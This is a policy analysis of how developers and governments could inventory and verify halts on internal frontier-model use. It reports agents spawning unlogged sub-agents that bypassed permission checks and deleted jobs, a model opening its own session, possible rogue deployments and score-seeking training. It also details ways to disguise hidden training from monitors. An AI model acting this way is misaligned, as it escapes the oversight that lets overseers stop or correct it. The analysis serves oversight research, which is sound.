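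The six weeks in CyberScoop's headline seem to refer to a different measure, a delay in training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei described this as a precaution, not a response to any incident. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) also links the six weeks to training and adds that Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Like any halt on training, this delay leaves existing models in use.

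Anthropic also plans to experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview but would restrict only that research, so staff could apparently use the model for other work from the first day. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model.

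That purpose may be difficult to separate from the rest. An agent that fixes a bug in the software for running experiments helps build the next model, even if the engineer who started it considers the job routine maintenance. Anthropic would have to decide which jobs count and which models advance the frontier.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps toward such a law, and Amodei calls a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Investors did not react badly to the measures. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, less than two weeks after they began trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a stop that interrupted the company's own work or sales.

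Outsiders may be able to learn more about the 14-day wait than they did about the summer's pauses. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators only after Amodei called for them in September, so they were not there when it paused its training environments in the summer.

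## Can a developer list every running copy of its model?

Anthropic and OpenAI can probably list most of the running copies of their models, but neither has shown that it can list all of them. Anthropic discovered one group of unlogged agents only after one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A halt would depend on a complete list because staff can only switch off the copies they know about.

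### What an inventory must record

One file of weights can supply many clusters, and one cluster can serve thousands of agents, so staff would not know what to stop from a list of clusters alone. The inventory also needs the stored files that someone could use to restart the model, and the passwords, access keys and other credentials that let people and programs use it.

| Entry | What to record |
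|---|---|
| Stored copy of the weights | Location, a fingerprint of the file, and who can read it |
| Serving cluster | Which copy it has loaded, on how many accelerators, and who runs it |
| Credential | Which models it unlocks, who holds it, and when it expires |
| Agent | Its owner, task and permissions, and any agents it has started |
| Derived model | Which model it came from, how staff made it, and where its own copies are |

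Product names don't reliably identify weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one set of weights but would appear as two models in a list of product names. A developer can avoid this by listing each file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same fingerprint. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so staff also have to keep track of derived models.

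Some derived models are altered versions of the original. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model can run on fewer chips, usually with slightly worse results. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests, and Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also trained an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, to study how the habit spread. A halt on Opus 4.8 that missed this version would leave the worst-behaved copy running.

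Developers can also train a different model on the original's output, which is called distillation. The new model need not share any weights with the original, so comparing files would not reveal the connection. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its products to test its defenses against copying by outsiders. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if the outsider collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and the resulting model gets better at tasks such as coding or hacking. The developer has no way to list the models that outsiders make this way.

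Inside the company, the difficulty is deciding which derived models an order should cover. Developers routinely use one model to generate training data for the next, so in a loose sense nearly every new model derives from its predecessors. An order covering all of them would halt most of the company's models, but if it covered none, staff could replace the halted model with a close imitation. A workable rule might cover any model that learned mainly from the halted one's output. The developer could apply this rule only if it had recorded which model produced each set of training data.

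### What existing records show and miss

Any developer could start an inventory from the logs of its job scheduler, the program that assigns accelerator chips to jobs. The scheduler records who asked for chips, how many they received and for how long. It may not record which model a job loaded or how many agents then used that model. A company with clusters at several cloud providers may also have several schedulers, each with its own logs.

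The inference gateway's records are closer to what a developer needs for a halt. The gateway can log the time, model, credential and number of tokens for each request. But it has no record of a model that researchers load directly onto their own chips for an experiment. It also records requests rather than agents. An agent sends no requests while it waits for a long test to finish, and ten agents with the same credential can look like one.

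A credential store lists the keys the company has issued, but not necessarily who is using them. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms obtained a key that gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that this access lasted about two weeks before Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, describes agents that review code or sort support tickets through service accounts, which belong to no individual person. This is sensible security practice because each account can have only the permissions its job requires. But somebody has to add to the inventory the name of a person who knows what the agent does and can agree to stop it.

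A developer's cloud accounts and bills show which machines and storage it rents. They help it find forgotten clusters that it is still paying for, but a bill does not show which model is running. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that securing the weights gets harder as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security. Each new provider also adds another set of records to the inventory.

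Outside evaluators' use of a model is even harder to include in the list. A developer knows which organizations it has given access to and can log their requests, but the evaluators may run agents on their own machines, with tools and permissions the developer cannot see. The July incidents that Anthropic reported happened in a third party's test environment. Anthropic has since admitted that its work on monitoring agents missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A complete inventory would therefore require each evaluator to keep its own list.

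Staff would still have to match all these records to each other. One agent might appear as a job number in the scheduler, a session in the gateway log and a service account in the credential store, with nothing to show that the three entries refer to the same agent. None of the records would include a stolen copy of the weights. Anthropic says its current protections are not designed to stop the most capable government hackers or sophisticated insiders.

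### Agents that start agents

Agents can make a list obsolete within minutes by starting other agents. Suppose an engineer starts one agent, which divides the job among ten others, and each of those starts ten more. One human action has produced 111 agents. If most of them finish within 20 minutes, a list that staff update hourly could miss nearly all of them and still include others that have already stopped.

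The engineer may not know that the extra agents exist. OpenAI describes a long-running internal model that started its own coding-agent session to reach a command-line tool. OpenAI judged the incident low-severity, and the model seems only to have been trying to finish its task. But a list of the sessions that people had opened would not have included the one the model started.

Anthropic's August risk report contains a more serious example. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents without the usual permission checks, and Anthropic was not monitoring these either. Staff found out about the agents when one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs.

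Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The cluster was one of the places where the company most needed a good list of running copies, yet it discovered the agents only because they broke something. If they had only read files or run experiments, staff might never have noticed them.

Anthropic has since added controls that it says would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use on its most sensitive clusters.

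METR has studied the same danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human knowing. It does not say that any agents did so. Anthropic's incident shows that something similar can happen by accident, when an agent has no motive beyond finishing a task.

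### How much Anthropic and OpenAI record

An inventory of running copies requires logging sessions but not monitoring them. A company logs a session by saving a record of it, and monitors the session by having a model or a person examine what happened.

Anthropic's automated monitors read all of some kinds of agent traffic, a sample of others, and none of certain uses that do not involve coding. Researchers then review about 50 of the most worrying cases a week by hand. Anthropic says that it logs most of the traffic it leaves out of monitoring, so a session that no monitor has read may still be on record. This makes its coverage better than the monitoring figures suggest, but Anthropic has not published what share of its internal use goes unlogged.

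Logs are also of little use until somebody searches them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched its records for cases in which a model had reached the open internet. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. One incident happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. A search for running copies should be much quicker, because it can look up the model's name and the time of the last request without interpreting what the model did. The logs would still need to be in one place and in a common format.

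After a halt, a developer can truthfully report that it found no more running copies of its model, but it can say that none remain only if it knows its records are complete. The same difficulty arose when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether it could affirm that these were the only incidents, and listed this among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered.

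A developer's reported monitoring coverage depends on which uses of its models it counts. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups, according to IT Brief Australia. That figure excluded other inference and training runs that used tools, not all of which OpenAI was monitoring.

OpenAI has since widened its requirements and must now monitor all inference in which Astra uses tools. For other models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, it must monitor reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. These rules should produce better records for the models that matter most, though OpenAI has not published what share of its total inference they cover.

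A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that outsiders should assume a company cannot see all its internal AI use unless the company says otherwise. This assumption seems right, especially for developers that have disclosed less than these two. The essay asks that, at a minimum, companies log all internal use of frontier models and analyze the logs afterward.

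### Checking the list against the chips

A developer can check its logs against the time its chips spend working. The example below uses invented round numbers.

Suppose a developer sets aside 10,000 accelerators for internal inference. In one day they provide

10,000 × 24 = 240,000 accelerator-hours.

The gateway logs show that the model produced 1.5 trillion tokens that day. Engineers have measured that, under normal load, each accelerator produces about 10 million tokens an hour. The logged tokens therefore account for

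1.5×10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 150,000 accelerator-hours.

The developer also runs other models to monitor this work, and the gateway does not log them. If monitoring takes 20% as much computing power as the inference it checks, which is OpenAI's estimate for its own system, it uses another 30,000 accelerator-hours. That leaves

240,000 − 150,000 − 30,000 = 60,000 accelerator-hours,

or a quarter of the total, that the logs do not explain.

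If those chips were running unlogged copies of the model at the normal rate, they could produce 600 billion tokens a day, enough for about 140,000 instances each generating 50 tokens a second around the clock. The true number is probably far smaller, and could be zero, because much of the gap may have an innocent explanation.

Idle chips are the most likely explanation for the gap. Developers keep spare capacity for busy periods, so many accelerators may sit idle at night while the scheduler still counts them as allocated. Others are loading weights, running tests or recovering from failures. Counters on the chips can show how long they were busy. If these showed 45,000 idle hours in the example, the unexplained gap would shrink to 15,000 hours.

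Batching makes the remaining gap uncertain. A chip has to read weights from its memory to produce each token, and it can use them for many sessions at once. A chip serving 100 sessions may therefore produce many times as many tokens in an hour as a chip serving five, although both are busy the whole hour. The figure of 10 million tokens an hour is an average, and it changes with the time of day and the length of the documents the model is reading.

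Small errors in this average can change the gap a great deal. At 12.5 million tokens an hour, the logged work and its monitoring would account for only 144,000 accelerator-hours, leaving a gap of 96,000 before subtracting idle time. At 8 million, they would account for 225,000, leaving a gap of 15,000. Engineers could use the idle time to rule out the rate of 8 million, because with 45,000 idle hours the chips worked for only 195,000 hours, fewer than the 225,000 that rate would require.

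A developer would learn more by repeating the calculation for each cluster and each hour than by calculating one total for the company. A cluster whose gap suddenly doubled would be worth investigating even if nobody knew the exact rate. A small gap can still hide a few unlogged sessions, because they add very little chip time when they run in a large batch. The method also covers only chips the developer knows about.

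Listing every copy is harder when a developer has more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, so an unexplained gap of 1% would be the equivalent of 17,400 H100s.

### What would make the list more complete

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims for "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by January 1, 2027. Anthropic plans to have AI search these records for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. If it succeeds, it will have most of the information it needs to list its running models. But the company will decide which activities are critical, and it describes the goal only as "moving toward" a state in which it can see everything. The records might omit a routine script that calls the model every night because it isn't considered critical, but a halt would have to stop that script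 too.

Anthropic has also begun to sign all its internal token traffic, which means attaching a code to the model's output so that other software can check where it came from and whether it has been changed. It has built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. After a halt, the prototype could show whether a service that was supposed to have switched to an older model was still running the halted one. It could not detect a copy whose output never passed through the system.

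Tighter control of the weights would reduce the number of places where an unlisted copy could start. Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to the weights, and it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to the systems that hold them.

Agent identifiers would help staff track agents started by other agents. Each agent would receive a unique code when it started, linked to its owner, model, permissions and the agent that started it. The code would accompany every request the agent sent and every job it launched. Staff could trace all 111 agents in the earlier example to one engineer and match entries in the scheduler to entries in the gateway log. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "traceable identity" and "auditability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

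Identifiers work only if the company's systems block agents that lack them. If Anthropic's cluster had done this, it would have either registered the unlogged sub-agents or blocked them. But older scripts would fail until somebody updated them, and busy teams would ask for exceptions. Any agents exempted this way could be missing from the list. An identifier can also be out of date, for instance when an agent's owner has left the company.

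Someone outside the teams that run the models should check whether these measures work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose auditors who report directly to the company's board and could examine logging, access to unreleased models and the protection of weights. Gomez and colleagues expect the results of such audits to stay valid longer than those of behavioral tests, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models do. They found little evidence that outside checks on frontier developers currently cover these controls.

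An annual audit could test how the company keeps its inventory, but the agents on the list would have changed long before the auditors finished. Gomez and colleagues discuss continuous auditing, which would keep up better but place more demands on staff. They also warn that giving auditors logs and code creates a security risk. They cite earlier work by Schuett, who doubted that auditors could stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

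Auditors could get around gaps in the logs by starting from the hardware. In the example with 10,000 accelerators, they might pick 1,000 at random and ask staff to match what each was running to an inventory entry. If every chip matched, the auditors could be 95% confident that no more than about 30 of the 10,000 were running something unlisted. At the normal rate, 30 chips could still support about 1,700 instances.

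## Why is internal inference harder to detect from outside than training?

A large training run synchronizes thousands of chips for weeks, which leaves a regular pattern in a data centre's power use and network traffic. Inference consists of many small, unrelated jobs and leaves no such pattern. Even an outsider who could recognize inference would not know whether customers or the developer's own researchers were using the model, because the chips do the same thing in both cases.

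The difficulty of detecting internal inference from outside matters if a government does not trust the developer's list of running copies. Inspectors would then want evidence that does not come from the developer's software.

### Chips, traffic, power and time

A training run needs a great many chips with fast connections between them, because they all update one set of weights. Inference needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the weights. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a group of 128 chips that could run text inference efficiently despite slow links to the outside. A developer with 100,000 chips could divide them into nearly 800 such groups and put them in different buildings. It could also move work between sites. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of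 Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) models inference as work that each data centre can either process itself or pass to another. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the images can distinguish an AI data centre from any other.

Traffic between chips differs even more. In training, groups of chips work on different examples and compute gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight. They have to combine their gradients before they update the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each gradient takes two bytes, and the groups exchange gradients every 10 seconds. Each group then sends

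10^12 × 2 ÷ 10 = 2×10^11 bytes a second.

In inference, a group sends out only text, at about four bytes per token. If each of its 128 chips produces 10 million tokens an hour, the invented rate from the earlier example, the group sends

128 × 10^7 × 4 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1.4×10^6 bytes a second,

which is about 140,000 times less. Developers can narrow this gap by compressing gradients or exchanging them less often, and methods for training across distant sites are improving.

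The same coordination produces the pattern in power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that each training step has a phase of heavy computation followed by a phase in which the chips mostly communicate and use about 30% less power. All the chips go through this cycle together, roughly once a second. In inference, the software adds and removes requests at every step, so power use varies irregularly.

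Independent fluctuations in power use also partly cancel out. If 10,000 chips that each vary by 200 watts train one model, the site's power use varies by 2 megawatts. If the same chips run inference in 100 independent groups, each group varies by 20 kilowatts, but the total varies by only about √100 times as much, or 200 kilowatts. With more groups, the total would vary even less.

Observers have weeks or months to notice a training run, while inference follows no comparable schedule. If a developer stopped using a model internally and let customers use the chips instead, a power meter might show no change.

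### How well can outsiders tell training from inference?

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed enforcing limits on large training runs by monitoring chips. In 2024, Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud companies could keep records and help enforce such rules. Both proposals need a reliable way to recognize training, even when the operator tries to disguise it. In 2026, researchers published several tests of this.

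In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used counters built into Nvidia chips to record nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. They built a classifier that used these recordings to judge whether a chip was training a model, and it was right 98.2% of the time. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. The hardest disguises to detect came from an attacker who knew how the classifier worked. The classifier caught only 43–87% of these when it had not seen the particular disguise before. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, partly because of the traffic between the chips.

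The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training. In a data centre with 10,000 chips serving customers, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms at a time, unless inspectors combined many readings. More fundamentally, the owner of the chips controls the software that reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software.

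An outside sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly downloadable models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power use when the software updates the weights, because the chip spends that time waiting for memory.

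Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. The most effective one mixed real inference with brief updates to a small set of added parameters. The classifier detected 48–88% of this training when it had not been trained on that disguise, and adding a check for the dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%. These results come from one chip, and inspectors would need physical access to every chip they wanted to measure.

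A meter on a building's power supply would be far less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a detector that follows the once-a-second training cycle even as its speed drifts. In five-minute observations with a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. But they tested it only on simulated data and had to build their own model of inference power use, which they have not checked against real measurements.

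They also warn that bulk inference, such as a large evaluation, can repeat synchronized steps and look like training. Developers do this kind of work internally. A meter could therefore pick up some internal use, but inspectors would probably mistake it for training.

All three studies treat inference as permitted work and try to find training hidden in it. A halt on internal use would instead require finding forbidden inference among permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests the most promising method on a single chip. Inspectors first record the electrical signature of the declared work and later flag anything that looks different, so they don't need examples of the forbidden work. Over a day of testing with a small model, the method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false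 alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

After a halt, inspectors could record the signatures of the models that staff may still use and flag everything else. There is some evidence this could work for inference. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the recorded signatures, the method flagged all of it as unfamiliar. But Kimpson did not try to tell one language model from another. Models of different sizes might have different signatures, though a retrained variant of a model would probably have the same signature as the original, because it performs nearly the same operations.

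The operator could also cheat while inspectors made the recordings. Kimpson found that adding 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made one kind of hidden training undetectable. The method then raised no false alarms, so inspectors would not have known that it had failed. A developer could similarly run the halted model during the recordings so that inspectors accepted its signature as normal.

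Inspectors also couldn't rely on electricity measurements to calculate how much computing the chips had done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computation.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. In the 413-second training step described earlier, a detector that looks for weight updates would find one in progress only about 2% of the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers get more out of inference and fine-tuning.

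### Is the model working for customers or for researchers?

Suppose a customer's engineer and one of the developer's researchers both ask the same model to find a bug in a script. The gateway could send both requests to the same chips, which would process them in one batch, using the same weights and the same kind of calculation for each. Even a perfect measurement of one chip could not show whether it was working for the customer or the developer, because it would be working for both at once.

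Internal inference would differ from customer inference only in which account sent the request and how someone used the answer. That information is in the developer's records or known to its staff. The time of day might offer a weak hint, since customers are busiest during working hours and research agents can run all night, but customers also run agents overnight.

A developer can also hide internal inference with almost no loss of speed or efficiency, by sending it to the same service that handles customers' requests. An operator who disguises training has to slow it down or make it less efficient, partly because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text.

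Internal use also lacks the outside signs of customer use described earlier, such as complaints and press coverage. Kwon and Casper add product launches and scrutiny from competitors to the list of missing signs. Scher and Thiergart expect the effects of powerful AI to be visible in the economy or in military operations, but they say its use for AI development or hacking may be hard to detect. Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

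If the halted model is still on sale, inspectors have to separate internal requests from customers' requests. If it is not, as with Anthropic's Model 2, any use of it is internal apart from testing by outside evaluators, so inspectors would need to know which model is running. That may be easier to establish from outside, though nobody has shown that sensors can do it.

A developer could help inspectors by keeping research and customer traffic on separate clusters, a separation that OpenAI's inference pause relied on. Inspectors could then treat any inference on a research cluster as internal. However, staff could still reach the model through the service customers use, and inspectors would have to let other models run on the research cluster.

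### Verification proposals that reach inference

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for checking whether states and companies follow rules on training and large-scale inference. One example rule, which is close to a halt on internal use, would bar an operator from continuing large-scale use of a model that poses unmanageable security risks. To check compliance, inspectors would look for new output from that model.

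The operator would first declare which models it had run, along with their inputs and outputs. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of this work on a secure cluster to check that the declared model produced the declared output. They would then use other evidence to check that the operator had not left anything out. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of such evidence, which they call layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

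Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for monitoring inference. Inspectors must know about every running copy of the model, and every copy must be subject to the required oversight. They think the best way to meet the first is to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. The table below compares this idea with their limits on connections between chips and with the layers in Baker and colleagues' system.

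| Proposal | What it measures | Who holds the data | What must still be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features (Baker and colleagues) | Signed records of models, inputs and outputs | The operator; inspectors get test results | Chips that their owners cannot tamper with, and software to recognize disguised work |
| Network taps (Baker and colleagues) | A sample of the data passing between chips or servers | Devices and a secure cluster that both sides trust | The taps, and a way to match traffic to declared work |
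| Physical sensors (Baker and colleagues) | Power, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Devices and a secure cluster that both sides trust | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and good estimates of the power each job needs |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence (Baker and colleagues) | What staff know and what agencies can find out | Inspectors or governments | Little new technology, but strong protection for whistleblowers |
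| Limited links between groups of chips (Scher and Thiergart) | How fast data can enter and leave each group | Inspectors, through site visits and cameras | Small changes to existing network equipment |
| Weights confined to one data centre (Scher and Thiergart) | Whether the weights leave, and what runs inside | The operator, under close monitoring | Security that withstands insiders and that outsiders can check |

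In the secure cluster, inspectors would own and guard the machines, while the operator would control what information left the building. Ideally, only a short result would leave, such as whether a model had passed a test. This would protect the weights and customers' data, but someone would have to build the clusters first.

The limits on links between chips are the closest to being ready, but they were designed to stop training and allow inference, so they would not help enforce a halt on internal use.

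Chip security features would reveal the most, but they are the furthest from being reliable. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart estimate that better chips would take at least two years to develop. A secure processor attached to existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

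Even a complete version of these systems might not show who the work was for. Running a job again can prove that a particular model produced an answer, but the result is the same whoever asked. The operator would also have to declare its prompts, and inspectors could search those for AI research. But customers do AI research too, so inspectors would need to know which account sent each prompt, and they would get that information from the developer.

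Physical sensors may also be too imprecise to detect small-scale use. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they expect smaller uses to escape the sensors. At the rate in the earlier example, a 1% measurement error at a site with 100,000 chips could hide about 55,000 instances of the model. Chip security features and network taps might detect such use if they worked as intended.

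In 2025, Scher and other researchers at MIRI drafted an international agreement. As Rahman and Tajdari describe it, the agreement would monitor and restrict or ban training above certain amounts of computation, while allowing inference. Enforcing it would therefore require a reliable way to distinguish training from inference on monitored chips. But a developer could comply fully and still use its existing models for research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

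### Does using many chips for a long time give a developer away?

Large-scale research needs a lot of hardware. In the earlier example, 800,000 instances took up an entire training cluster. A developer could use the many chips that already serve customers at its known sites. It would not need to build a secret data centre, which it could hardly do at that size without suppliers, power companies or intelligence agencies noticing.

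Time is a better argument, because the longer hidden work runs, the more weak evidence inspectors can combine. Suppose a detector flags 1% of five-minute observations when only permitted work is running, and 2% when hidden work is running too. A single observation is almost useless. But over 30 days, or 8,640 observations, inspectors would expect about 86 flags from permitted work alone and about 173 with the hidden work. The first number would typically vary by only about nine by chance, so the difference would be obvious. This assumes that the errors are independent, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham warn that in a real data centre they may not be.

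Their own results show how much watching for longer can help. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. When they watched 200 simulated runs continuously, they caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In small-scale tests, the same disguise also required 93% more computing power to train an equally good model. Internal use can continue for as long as a model is useful, so inspectors would have even more time to detect it than to detect a training run.

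But longer observation helps only if there is a difference to detect. In 25 of the 200 runs, the training signal was so close to ordinary inference that the test would not have detected training no matter how long it ran. Internal and customer use of the same model would be at least as hard to tell apart, because the calculations are the same. Inspectors would do better to compare the model's total output with what the company sells, which is the reasoning behind a cap on internal inference.

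Long observation is more promising when a halt also bans customers from using the model. A different model might have a slightly different electrical signature, and small differences could add up over months. Researchers could test this now by recording several similar models on the same chips.

Widespread, prolonged use also involves many people. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Hundreds of engineers using a banned model every day would be much harder to keep secret than a few people running a small experiment. The engineers would also know whether the model was being used for customers or for the company's own research, so reporting laws and evaluators inside the company may reveal more about internal use than sensors can.

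## What do laws and outside evaluators reveal about internal use?

California, New York and the European Union require developers to report on the risks of internal use, but none clearly requires a list of the models a company is running. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI and can see much more. But the companies have to agree to their presence, so a government planning a halt cannot count on them for information.

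### What the laws require

| Law | What developers report about internal use | To whom | How often | Would it show what is running now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same summary, plus a registration statement about the company | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts; registration at least every two years | No, unless the office adopts further rules |
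| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general safety framework, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market | EU AI Office | When a model goes on the market, and after material changes | Not reliably, and perhaps not at all for a model that stays inside the company |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its rules on internal use apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, according to the text in the legal database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

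The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of such risks from internal use, but the law does not specify what the summary must contain. A company could apparently comply by writing that it had assessed its most capable agents and found the risk low, without naming them or stating how many there were.

SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to a third party. Anthropic could therefore use Model 2 internally indefinitely without publishing a report. It disclosed the model anyway, probably because its policy, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, extends its risk reports to internal models that may be riskier than its public ones.

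Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days and say whether internal use was involved. The narrow definition covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic would probably not have to report that unlogged sub-agents deleted jobs on its cluster, because nobody was hurt and it believes the deletion was a mistake.

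Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and signed amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amendments bring it into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

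The registration statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and three people who can answer official inquiries, but it does not have to list any models. The three contacts would be the most useful part on the day of a halt.

But New York could require more information without passing another law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could use these powers to require an inventory of internal models, though only for models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer might argue that the law doesn't cover a model that its staff in California run on servers in Texas.

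The office is also new. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration in November. The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Both state laws could face a federal challenge. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to sue over state AI laws that conflict with federal policy (Spangler, 2026).

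The European rules could reveal the most, but how far they apply is uncertain. Kwon and Casper explain that the AI Act covers systems a company puts into service "for own use", and that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. On this reading, the Act would cover most internal agents. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, would then require a report on each model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report must describe how the developer uses the model, including to develop and evaluate other models.

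Yet Kwon and Casper also conclude that if a model stays inside the company, regulators would mainly receive a "high-level description" of the company's safety processes, because the detailed reports are required only when the company places the model on the market. These two readings are hard to reconcile, and Kwon and Casper say that key boundaries of the Act remain untested. Until the AI Office or a court settles the question, a developer could plausibly withhold a report on a model like Model 2.

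In August 2026, the EU gained powers to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These powers would be easiest to use against a model whose release the developer has announced.

### Why the reports leave so much out

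Kwon and Casper find that all these laws rely on the developer's judgment of what is reportable. Both state laws require a company to explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A company might consider a model experimental for months while hundreds of researchers use it every day.

Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily throughout February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but the company need not report this ahead of schedule if it considers each change too small to matter. The EU's code is better on this point because access to more tools or an increase in inference can require an update, although the developer still decides whether the change is material.

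The hardest problem is that officials need some information before they can know what else to demand. A federal bill that Kwon and Casper examine, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights. That is far more than any state law provides, but the department would first have to know that a company had a model worth requesting. New York's register identifies the companies, which solves half of this problem.

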